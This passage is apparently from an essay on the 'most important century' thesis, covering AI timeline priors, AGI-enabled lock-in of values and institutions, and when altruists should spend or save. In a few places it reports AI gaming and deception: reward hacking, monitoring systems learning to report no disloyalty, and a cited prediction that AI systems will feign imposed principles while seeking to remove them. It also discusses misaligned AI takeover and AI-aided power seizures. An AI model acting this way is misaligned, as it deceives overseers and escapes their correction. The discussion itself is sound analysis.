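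Karnofsky also distrusted any habit of thought that would reliably lead people in the most important century to deny that they lived in it. That is a fair warning against refusing to look at evidence, but it doesn't show that the habit is usually wrong, since people in every other century would be right to follow it.

For T itself, he relied on a narrower calculation. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) estimated when AGI would arrive while ignoring almost everything about how AI works. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

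Laplace's rule gives this person a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected that figure because the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year of research. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies. If the first-year chance is 1 in *X*, and *n* years have passed without success, the simplest form of his model gives:

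P(AGI in the next *m* years) = *m* ÷ (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

This is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%, with *X* = 300, 64 years of failure up to 2020, and the 16 years from then to 2036. Laplace's rule is the case *X* = 2. Counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years raises the result, because both were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain much of the total. Davidson averaged these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached the 8% by 2036 that Karnofsky cited. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

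His correction lowers the earlier estimate from failed predictions, which used Laplace's rule to give T a starting probability of 12% over ten years. With *X* = 300 and 70 years of failure, the starting probability is under 3%. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 8 then raises it to about 18%, whereas the same alarm would raise 12% to about 53%. The choice of prior can matter as much to the sceptical case as the failed predictions do.

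### The likelihood ratio inside a forecast

We can work out how strong a forecaster takes the evidence to be by dividing the odds in their forecast by the odds in their prior. Someone who started from Davidson's prior of 8% (odds of about 0.087) and now forecasts 50% (odds of 1) has treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of about 11.5. The ratio would be 99 with a prior of 1% and about 4.6 with a prior of 18%.

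Karnofsky's forecasts from 2021 show that there isn't one such number for each forecaster:

| AGI or transformative AI by | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The first ratio is a minimum, because he said "more than 10%". In 2021 he evidently thought the details of AI were good evidence for arrival this century, but he did not claim they were strong evidence for arrival within 15 years. He noted that the comparison slightly understates the prior, because Davidson's figures are for AGI and transformative AI might arrive without AGI.

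The ratio of 11.5 covers everything learned from AI since 1956, not just the evidence of 2025 and 2026, because Davidson's imaginary observer hasn't heard of any AI system built since then. Someone who raised their probability from 10% in 2021 to 50% now has updated by a ratio of 9 over those years. Six of the 16 years covered by Davidson's figure have also passed without AGI. If the prior for the remaining ten is about 5%, a forecast of 50% implies a ratio of 19.

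By this standard, forecasts of 50% by 2036 are bold but not absurd. The ratio of 5.4 estimated above raises a prior of 8% to about 32%, and a prior of 5% to about 22%. To reach 50% with that ratio, a forecaster would have to start at about 16%, near the top of Davidson's range. A forecaster who started lower would have to judge the evidence two or three times as strong, for instance by thinking that a long-wait world would rarely have produced METR's trend.

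Somebody else's forecast already contains a prior. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% and moves to 50%. The forecaster has then treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3, and a reader who starts at 8% and accepts that ratio should end at about 17%. A reader who instead adopts the 50% and then raises it because of METR's chart counts the chart twice if the forecaster had already used it.

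Multiplying the ratios implied by different forecasters would be a similar error, because most of them have read the same few documents. If five forecasters each imply a ratio of 11.5, treating the ratios as independent gives about 200,000, which would make T practically certain from any reasonable prior. Zvi reports that in November 2026 METR's assessment of Anthropic moved many people towards earlier dates. Those changes all rest on one piece of evidence, most of which only METR and Anthropic have seen. If METR misjudged it, many of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

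## Whether advanced AI could fix the long-run future

Claim D is that transformative AI will settle what happens over the next million years. This could be false even if transformative AI is near. The most detailed defence of the claim is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the future as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

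Other definitions are stricter. Ord calls a future locked in when its key features are almost impossible to change. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including an earlier one by Riedel that requires a single AI authority at the top of the world order, with values that never change. The definition based on uncertainty suits D better, because a ruler who could change course but never will has settled the future as surely as one who can't. It also allows for degrees, since an event can remove only some of the uncertainty.

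### From one superintelligence to a whole generation

Bostrom and Yudkowsky popularized a scenario in which a self-improving AI system gains what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that nobody can stop it, and so can impose its goals, or its makers' goals, on the future. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that MacAskill quotes, Bostrom was more cautious than people sometimes remember, and wrote only that the first superintelligence "might well" get such an advantage.

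Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how fast AI improves. If a rival follows the same path six months behind the leader, and some measure of capability doubles every four months, the leader's capability is always about 2.8 times the rival's. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 64, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million. At anything like today's pace, a lead of a few months would probably not let one system dictate terms to the world. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's scenario requires much faster progress or a much longer lead.

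Shulman's more general version doesn't depend on there being a single winner. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* credits him with the idea that the most pivotal moment comes when people learn to engineer the motives and values of the next generation, whether through AI, genetic engineering or more effective brainwashing. C. S. Lewis had feared much the same thing. Parents and rulers have always tried to pass on their values, but their successors have always changed them.

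MacAskill develops this idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects that most new beings after AGI will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose. A dictator could then design citizens who approve of the regime, and so would not need secret police. Free societies might also stop changing. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, a generation that designs its successors to share its moral views could end that progress without meaning to.

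But groups that can design their successors may still disagree with one another. If a thousand groups each design their own, each group's values may last while the balance of power among them keeps shifting. The future also stays fixed only if each generation wants its successors to design their own successors in the same way. If one generation chose to create open-minded successors, the future would no longer be fixed.

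### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible. They mean much the same thing by AGI as Davidson does, and they don't assume superintelligence.

Values must first survive as information. We can still read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about technologies they never imagined. With AGI, people could store a mind that understood their values well enough to apply them to new cases. It might be a software copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning what its makers meant. Because this mind would be digital, ordinary error correction could protect it. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. Keeping copies on different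 continents protects against earthquakes and other local disasters.

The institution also needs staff who act on the stored values, and Finnveden and colleagues would use AGI systems instead of people. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough, because the systems could do the job even if they were no smarter than people, slow, expensive to run, and only roughly faithful to their makers' values.

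Even well-aligned systems might drift from their original goals as they learned about the world. For difficult decisions, the institution could therefore start fresh copies of the original mind, brief each copy differently, and compare their answers. If some argument reliably changed its systems' goals, the institution could keep that argument away from them. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

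Finally, the institution must survive enemies and disasters. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, loyal AI systems could do all the work it depended on and watch anyone who might threaten it. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving such disasters for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better, because germs couldn't infect it and nuclear power could keep it running if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun. To last billions of years, it would have to leave the Earth, and it might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself.

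| Step | Technology it assumes | Politics it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Store the values | Digital minds that can interpret a goal, with many protected copies | Those in power agree on what to store |
| Pursue them faithfully | AI that people can align, test and reset | No rival forces the institution to use faster, less reliable AI |
| Defend the institution | Enough loyal AI for all essential work and surveillance | One power dominates, or the major powers join together |

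Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure of those about alignment and drift. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Their argument has a timing problem, because only an institution that is already dominant can rely on slow, heavily tested AI. A government might therefore have to defeat its rivals, or reach a settlement with them, before it had the reliable AI that was supposed to keep it in power. If nobody solves alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with the wrong goals to take over. They don't discuss whether those systems could keep their own values stable, so D remains open in that case.

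### Rivals, drift and misstated values

Past regimes have fallen because of foreign powers, changes after a ruler's death, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes. The threat from foreign powers seems the hardest to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, and even complete loyalty at home would not have prevented that.

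MacAskill sees two ways for values to last without a single world power. Rival countries could build military and police AI that enforced a treaty between them, provided each side could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every country kept what it had. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them, so a permanent advantage for defence would be new. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that AI might let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation hurt the country itself. That might deter attackers, but it could also turn a false alarm into a disaster.

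The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age. Ending ageing alone would therefore do little to prolong most dictators' rule, because they would still face coups, revolts and invasions.

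Loyal AI matters more because it could make a regime independent of its people's beliefs. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) draws on research in economics to argue that institutions and values help each other persist. An institution loses support when people's values change, which can happen because it no longer rewards those values. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a regime could survive after most people had stopped believing in it, removing a check on rulers that has existed throughout history.

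Stating the values incorrectly is a different kind of problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody could write down a complete mathematical account of what we value, because no physically possible computer could evaluate every situation the account would have to cover. AI systems already exploit gaps in how their goals are specified through reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what their designers wanted.

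This is a good reason to doubt that people could lock in exactly what they intended. Lock-in could still happen, because an AI system could defend a badly stated goal as persistently as a good one. Finnveden and colleagues also propose storing a mind that can judge new cases, which doesn't require a complete formula. Reward hacking would threaten stability only if it damaged the institution, for example if the systems that check for disloyalty learned to report none regardless of what they found.

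### Revision from within, distant colonies and partial lock-in

An institution's own goals might also change. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced AI systems will pretend to hold the principles people impose on them while looking for ways to delete those principles. Systems that shared our values would have no such motive, just as a person who cares about others would refuse a pill that turned them into a psychopath. If this is right, values that AI systems share will last longer than rules forced on them. But the paper's prediction is speculative, and an institution able to read its systems' internal computations might detect the ones that were pretending.

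People could also design a lasting institution to allow revision. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such a constitution could last a million years and leave nearly every important question open. Its founders would have settled who makes the decisions, but later people would still have plenty of influence over the results. People who reflected for long enough might also all reach much the same moral conclusions, wherever they started. In that case AI would have settled little, because the outcome was already likely.

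Space settlement could make lock-in either easier or harder. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. If each craft carried the same protected values, the colonies could keep those values without communicating. But if a colony's values did drift, nobody could quickly correct them, since the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across.

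If many independent groups settled space, they might permanently lose the ability to coordinate. Finnveden and colleagues count that as a lock-in too, though it would lock in disagreement. If defenders could also hold a star system against any attacker, the groups that were strongest when settlement began might keep most of the galaxy. Each could still do as it liked with its share, and the values pursued across the galaxy would remain hard to predict.

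Lock-in could be partial on Earth as well. A treaty might permanently ban one kind of weapon and leave everything else to politics. MacAskill argues that even extinction might determine less about the future than it seems to. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were one half, the chance that our region stayed empty would be about 25%.

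### John Adams and earlier attempts to fix the future

People have believed before that their institutions would determine the distant future. In Liberty Fund's *Portrait of John Adams*, Adams wrote that the liberty or servitude of millions to come was "certainly to be influenced, perhaps decided" by the institutions and example of his own generation. He wrote elsewhere that he expected American institutions to last for thousands of years.

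Adams wasn't always so hopeful. In an October 1787 letter to Thomas Jefferson, quoted in Futility Closet's *Vision* (2015), he feared that their life's work would be "thrown away in the next generation". He thought a coming war would make America rich and powerful, and that wealth and power would affect American minds as they had affected European ones, a change people now call value drift.

So far neither the hope nor the fear has come true. The American constitution is still in force after more than two centuries, but Americans have amended it 27 times and abolished the slavery it once protected. MacAskill thinks the founders could still shape the very long run. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas, the AI transition might make some of the founders' values last indefinitely.

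Attempts to destroy a set of values have sometimes had more lasting success. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Yet the Catholic Church couldn't keep Europe Catholic, and by the late sixteenth century Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass in England. Lock-in requires a regime to permanently prevent new rivals from arising, which is much harder than eliminating one existing rival.

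For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of collapse must average no more than about 1 in 14,000 per century. The American constitution's two centuries of success are far too short a record to show a risk that low. MacAskill replies that past instability doesn't prove that the future will be unstable. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but friction eventually brings it to rest. He expects society to settle in a similar way once people have discovered nearly all the technology there is to discover. If that takes thousands of years, however, new inventions will keep disrupting societies long after the AI transition.

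### Why an early lock-in pre-empts later ones

All else equal, an earlier century is more likely to be decisive than a later one, because the first permanent lock-in prevents any others. This is why Ord's prior declines with time. Suppose each century, starting with ours, has a 1% chance of lock-in if none has happened yet. The chance that lock-in happens in our century is then 1%, in the hundredth 0.37%, and in the thousandth less than one in two million. Being first gives our century only a 1% chance, so singling it out requires separate evidence that lock-in is unusually likely now. If AI raises this century's chance to 30%, while later centuries stay at 1%, no later century has more than a 0.7% chance of being the decisive one.

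Finnveden and colleagues also argue that a society with a fixed chance each century of entering a permanently stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 0.1% per century, the probability of lock-in within a million years is above 99.99%. This is a good argument for lock-in at some time, but it doesn't favour our time over another. It also requires the stable state to be almost impossible to leave. If a society had a 1% chance per century of entering the state and the same chance of leaving it, it would spend only half its time there in the long run.

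MacAskill accepted in his chapter that extinction or lock-in could eliminate later people's opportunities, but he treated this as a reason to discount the future and left it out of his measure of leverage. For an altruist who saves money, the risk is that it will be useless by the time somebody wants to spend it. That risk has to be high to outweigh the gains from saving. In MacAskill's example, an altruist's share of the world economy grows sevenfold in 200 years. A 50% chance of lock-in before then reduces the expected gain to about three and a half times, and only a chance above about 86% eliminates it. A smaller chance could justify spending now only if people today can do more with their money than later people could.

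### From possible to likely

For years, even defenders of the case for permanent lock-in considered it thin. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but mainly about what is feasible. It says little about whether people would want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, and allows that almost nobody might.

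In a 2025 essay, MacAskill makes the bolder claim that "persistent path-dependence" is reasonably likely within our lifetimes. This occurs when an event could easily have gone otherwise, and its effects last for a good part of civilisation's future and predictably make that future better or worse. He expects this mainly because powerful people usually try to stay in power. AI could help them do so, and longer lives would give them a selfish reason to care about the distant future.

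Locking in the future wouldn't require a permanent solution at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the last, it has about a 17% chance of completing the 17 stages needed to reach a million years. If the risk of failure also halves at each stage, starting from 10%, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. But if the stages stay at ten years, each with a 10% risk of failure, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving the first century.

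Lock-in might also happen without anyone intending it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rely on AI systems to allocate resources and gradually lose the ability to govern without them. By 2050 those systems are still following the values of 2026, although people's values have changed. This scenario requires people to stop updating the systems they depend on. AI companies currently replace their leading models too often for any model's values to have become entrenched.

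MacAskill also expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, though this is a rough estimate. He attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover. A one in three chance that this century settles everything would give the same expected fall as certainty that it settles a third of the variance.

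On MacAskill's estimate, this century settles one third of the variance and leaves two thirds to later centuries. One third is much less than in the Bostrom and Yudkowsky version of D, where the AI transition determines nearly everything. This century could still settle more than any other, but if the next one settled half of what was left, the two would be equal. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement and isn't derived from a model.

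### What we can observe so far

The evidence for D is still mostly argument. Error correction is an exception, since engineers routinely use it and understand the mathematics well. But it shows only that reliable storage, one part of a lock-in, is possible. Similarly, MacAskill points to leaders in Russia, China, Turkey and elsewhere who have recently extended their power, but their success shows only that people try to entrench themselves, which we would expect even if permanent lock-in were impossible.

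Some evidence suggests that AI systems can keep values that nobody wanted them to have. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that systems have learned racist and sexist views from people, and that developers struggle to remove these views completely. This makes accidental lock-in somewhat more plausible, but it also makes deliberate lock-in look harder, because developers who can't fully remove a view they dislike probably can't install exactly the values they want either.

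The race between AI companies gives some evidence about whether one of them could gain a decisive advantage. METR found that Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in pace, which makes it more plausible that a small lead could grow into a large one. But part of Anthropic's recent progress came from catching up with its rivals, which would be surprising if early leads were already becoming impossible to close.

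Researchers could test directly whether AI systems keep their goals as they learn. Running one system for ten years would reveal very little, because a system whose goals failed on average once a century would have about a 90% chance of lasting the decade without failure, while one stable enough to last a million years would be almost certain to. Because AI systems are easy to copy, researchers could instead run a thousand copies for the same ten years. They would expect about 100 failures from the less stable design and almost certainly none from the more stable one. This would be evidence about goal drift, but not about whether rival governments would ever accept rule by a single institution.

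## An eventful era and an era in which one person can do much

The AI transition could settle the long-run future without anyone alive today being able to change the outcome. Claim L, that people now have exceptional leverage over that outcome, depends on what one more researcher or million dollars would achieve.

### Pivotal times when nobody could do much

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill uses hunter-gatherers as an example of people who had little leverage at a pivotal time. He accepts that they could have done more to speed up technology than anyone can today, but doubts they could have known that innovation was a good way to help the distant future. Before the seventeenth century, people didn't even have the concept of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

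A commenter under the essay raised a harder case, in which about 70 people settled North America and one of them helped hunt a bison that kept the group alive. That hunter may have decided whether the continent would have people on it, but a well-informed altruist in the hunter's place would have hunted the same bison. The commenter suggested measuring leverage by the difference between what an altruist would do and what the person would have done anyway. By that standard, even if the leading AI company is pivotal, an engineer there has little leverage if they fix a fault that a colleague would have fixed a week later.

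MacAskill's comparison of the seventeenth and twentieth centuries shows how population and knowledge trade off. If the twentieth century settled twice as much of the future but had five times as many people, then the average person in the seventeenth century settled two and a half times as much as the average person in the twentieth. They would still have had less leverage if their chance of using resources well was below 40% of a twentieth-century person's.

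People may also be unable to influence a lock-in even though its outcome is open. Two AI companies might be equally close to a breakthrough and have different plans for using it, and the future might depend on which happened to try the right experiment first. Even though the era would be as pivotal as any could be, a donor who couldn't tell which plan was better would have no reason to fund either company and should spend the money on something else.

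Leverage also varies between people who live at the same time. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic, who couldn't use today's opportunities to protect the long-run future even if those opportunities were the best in history. L can therefore be true of only a few thousand people. For an altruist deciding when to spend, the relevant people are those who could receive the money. MacAskill suggests thinking of them, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines for converting resources into good outcomes.

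### Mogensen on whose beliefs count

MacAskill uses our own probabilities to measure everyone's leverage, including that of people in the past. Mogensen points out that this conflicts with MacAskill's main reason for thinking that people in the past had little leverage, which is that they knew too little. If we use our own probabilities, their ignorance doesn't reduce the good they could have done, but only kept them from knowing how much that was. The same problem applies to their mistaken moral beliefs, which made them less likely to choose the best option but didn't make it unavailable.

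Mogensen's repair is to imagine someone in the past who was trying to do as much good as possible. We use that person's beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and our own beliefs to judge the result. A rich altruist in 1600 who believed that witches could summon storms might have paid for witch trials. We believe those trials would have done harm, so by this test the altruist had little leverage despite their wealth.

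The repaired definition also works for comparisons with the future. In MacAskill's example, you have a 60% chance of using a unit of resources well, and a later person has an 80% chance. Passing the unit on is then worth up to 0.2 units of value to you, and it is the better choice unless more than a quarter of the unit would be lost on the way.

Mogensen finds it unclear whether MacAskill means to compare times only by how much good direct spending does, or by how much better it is than investing. Suppose a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1920 and 20 today, whether people spent it directly or invested it. The value of direct spending would have risen twentyfold, but the rise would be no reason to save, because spending and investing would have been equally good at every date.

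This example works only if most investments are lost or misused before they can do much good. Someone in 1600 who could have passed the whole unit on to 1920 would have achieved at least 5 by investing it. Heavy losses are quite likely over several centuries. A commenter on the 2019 essay knew of no reliable way to pass resources to future centuries and thought this was a major reason to spend now. But if transformative AI arrives by 2036, the wait is ten years or less, and people can usually save money for that long. Mogensen's objection therefore weakens MacAskill's argument from history more than the case for saving until just before the AI transition.

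### Crowding and the altruist of 1960

In their exchange under the 2019 essay, MacAskill and Carl Shulman largely agreed on what determines leverage. It is higher when there are decisive moments that people can influence and when people know how to influence them for the better. It is lower when the population is larger, when others spend more on the same goals, and when an earlier event is more likely to have already settled the matter. MacAskill added that leverage is zero, however small the population, if there are no decisive moments or nobody knows how to use them.

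They disagreed about how much each factor matters. Shulman gave most weight to crowding. He argued that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics achieves far more per person than making an established field 1% larger. Eradicating smallpox likewise did far more good for its cost than the health projects available now, when many more people work on global health. He compared this to financial markets, where an investment keeps unusually high returns only until most investors recognise its value.

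If the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its total resources *R*, one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*R*. Crowding would then reduce what an extra person achieves to a tenth as the field grows from 100 people to 1,000. Real fields may not follow this formula. MacAskill expects many projects to have fixed costs and economies of scale. An extra person might therefore achieve more in a team of 20 than alone, and crowding would reduce leverage only beyond that size.

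Shulman claims that an altruist in 1960 may have been better placed than one today to reduce long-run risks, mainly because the field was less crowded then. MacAskill had written that an altruist even a few decades ago wouldn't have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman replied that scientists had discussed both long before. MacAskill then conceded that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", but he remained unsure that he would have picked out AI in the 1950s from the other dangers people discussed. One commenter guessed that an altruist movement at that time would have spread its efforts more evenly, perhaps studying nuclear winter earlier and worrying a lot about stable totalitarian rule.

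Shulman's claim seems strongest for nuclear and biological weapons. Governments were already building both, and he thinks better arms control could have made a large difference. The claim is weaker for AI. An altruist who trusted I. J. Good's forecasts would have expected intelligent machines by about 1978 and might have spent everything on making rule-based programs safe. MacAskill notes that researchers did not learn how well deep learning works, or what technical safety research should therefore involve, until the 2010s. Some early work on the theory of controlling AI could have remained useful, but much of the rest would have been about the wrong kind of machine.

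The claim also depends on the distinction between spending and investing that Mogensen criticised. Shulman's altruist of 1960 would have reduced risk largely by building new fields. If field-building counts as investment, it adds nothing to 1960's leverage on MacAskill's definition, even if it was the best thing anyone could have done. It seems better to count it as direct work when the field's purpose is to reduce a particular risk, because a donor can't get the same result by leaving money in a bank.

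### Whether leverage has risen with knowledge

MacAskill argues from history that later people will have more leverage than we do. He says leverage has risen over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so leverage should keep rising.

MacAskill's clearest case is an educated European in 1600, who typically believed that mice grew from piles of straw and that slavery was natural. That person couldn't have known how long humanity might last, and could have done nothing about an asteroid even after seeing it coming. MacAskill admits that the case is less clear for 1920 or 1970, but thinks it still holds. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. He also lists open questions whose answers could change what altruists should do, such as how large a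 disaster would have to be to kill everyone, and how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

Much of this is persuasive for 1600. Someone who has never heard of a problem has almost no chance of solving it on purpose, so learning that it exists can multiply their leverage many times. Once people know about a problem, further learning brings smaller gains. Going from a 60% to an 80% chance of choosing well raises leverage by only a third, and a modest increase in crowding can cancel that. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest over centuries, and Shulman's over the decades after someone has identified a problem.

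Mogensen adds that MacAskill mostly compares the past with the present. He says little about whether people in 1500 had more leverage than people in 1300, so his evidence suggests something closer to a single rise than a steady trend. The claim that we have more leverage than everyone before us is also improbable on MacAskill's own uniform prior. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill evidently thinks ordinary historical knowledge can overcome those odds, so he can't reject H merely because it starts with odds that low.

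Moral knowledge complicates the argument further. In the 2019 essay, MacAskill grants that Victorians who cared only about promoting Victorian values would have preferred to act at once, since later people would have spent the Victorians' savings on other ends. Saving makes sense for people who expect their successors to have better values, or at least similar ones. Altruists today can't count on this if most future minds are AI systems with designed values.

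The argument from history also assumes that opportunities will last long enough for people to use their better knowledge, which Claim D contradicts. Historians learn more every year about how people should have voted in 1932, but nobody can vote in that election now. Similarly, people after a complete lock-in could understand the AI transition far better than we do but have no leverage over it. If a lock-in is near, MacAskill's trend in knowledge favors people in the last years before it.

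### How a near AI transition changes the comparison

A near transition leaves savings little time to grow. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about sevenfold in 40 years but only about 1.6-fold in ten. An altruist who could wait 40 years should therefore save unless money does at least seven times as much good now as it would then. If they could wait only ten years, money would need to do just 1.6 times as much good now to justify spending it. The shorter wait doesn't change anyone's leverage, which concerns direct spending.

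AI's progress also attracts money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, and building data centres doesn't directly crowd out safety work. But $1 million fell from about 1 part in 410,000 of the four companies' capital spending in 2025 to 1 part in 725,000 of the plan for 2026. If a donor's influence over the industry depended on their share of spending, waiting from 2025 to 2026 would have reduced it by 43%, far more than the money could have earned in that time.

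Such growth can't continue for long, because at 77% a year the four companies' spending would exceed the size of today's world economy within about ten years. MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI's rise from a tiny part of the economy to a large one is a one-time change, and that this is a reason to expect unusually fast progress in the next five to ten years. People who act early in that rise may have an advantage that no later generation gets.

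Crowding among altruists matters more directly, and it makes L partly self-defeating. As the evidence for T and D becomes more convincing, more people should start working to influence the AI transition, and each extra person can add less. Shulman expected members of a movement concerned with the long run to lose leverage for this reason as the movement grew. On the logarithmic formula, if the evidence makes the field five times as large, an extra person achieves a fifth as much as before.

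A crowded cause can also become less crowded. MacAskill imagined that the altruist movement and its largest funder might have vanished in 150 years, in which case anyone who had saved for that time could do a great deal. Shulman thought savings could be useful as insurance against a major donor abandoning an important cause. A donor who expects transformative AI by 2036 still has Shulman's reason to save some money, since a large funder could withdraw in 2031, but has no reason to plan for MacAskill's scenario in 2176.

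Rapid change also makes plans less reliable. MacAskill points out that in a stable world, people who care about the distant future have good opportunities that almost everyone else neglects because the benefits come late. They lose this advantage when technology changes quickly, because long-term plans then depend on predicting inventions. For example, a safety method designed for one kind of AI system may be useless before its developers finish testing it.

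The last years before the transition could be even more difficult. MacAskill asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine that all the technological change since 1925 had happened in ten years, while people and institutions worked no faster. The atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima about three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought the Americans would probably have acted more aggressively if they had had only 24 hours to decide. So people in 2035 may know much more about AI than we do and still make worse decisions about it, because they have less time.

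Suppose, for illustration, that by the eve of a transition in 2036, five times as many resources go into steering AI, half of today's opportunities have closed, and altruists have an 80% chance of using a unit of resources well. Whether they have more leverage than altruists today depends on how good today's chances are:

| | 40% chance of choosing well today | 5% chance of choosing well today |
|---|---|---|
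| Gain from better knowledge | × 2 | × 16 |
| Loss from crowding | ÷ 5 | ÷ 5 |
| Loss from closed opportunities | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |
| Leverage in 2036 relative to today | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Value of saving until then relative to spending today | 0.33 | 2.6 |

Even if two donors accept the same evidence about when AI will arrive, the one who thinks present safety work has a fair chance of being useful should therefore spend most of the money now, while the one who thinks we hardly understand the problem should save most of it. For the second donor, the best use of money might be research that raises the chance of safety work being useful from 5% towards 40%.

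### Which problems can wait for better advisers

AI itself might provide the missing knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think later systems could help with policy, forecasting and even moral philosophy. On balance they expect AI to improve reasoning, although people could also use the same abilities to spread false beliefs.

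Having good AI advisers later would be a reason to wait. If safety researchers everywhere eventually became 12 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff say they already are, they could do in about a month what takes a year today.

One could go further and argue that only alignment needs attention now. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and other preparations will have been pointless. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, searching for new drugs by hand helps people only until then.

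But other dangers may arrive before AI is good enough to deal with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. The group would then own the more powerful AI that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI systems could take over by themselves, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power.

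Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. They also suggest that countries agree to send no spacecraft beyond the solar system for a while, so that they could use advice from superintelligent AI to decide how to share what lies there.

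Human institutions take time to change, whatever advice they receive. Countries can need years to negotiate a treaty, and officials need time to learn enough to judge what an AI system tells them. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, the American president will probably be the winner of the 2028 election, and superintelligent advice will come too late to affect who that is. Governments may also be slow to use such advice. MacAskill expects private companies to hand work over to AI much sooner than governments, which face procurement rules and privacy concerns. People could begin removing those obstacles now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting AI help even a few months earlier might be enormously useful.

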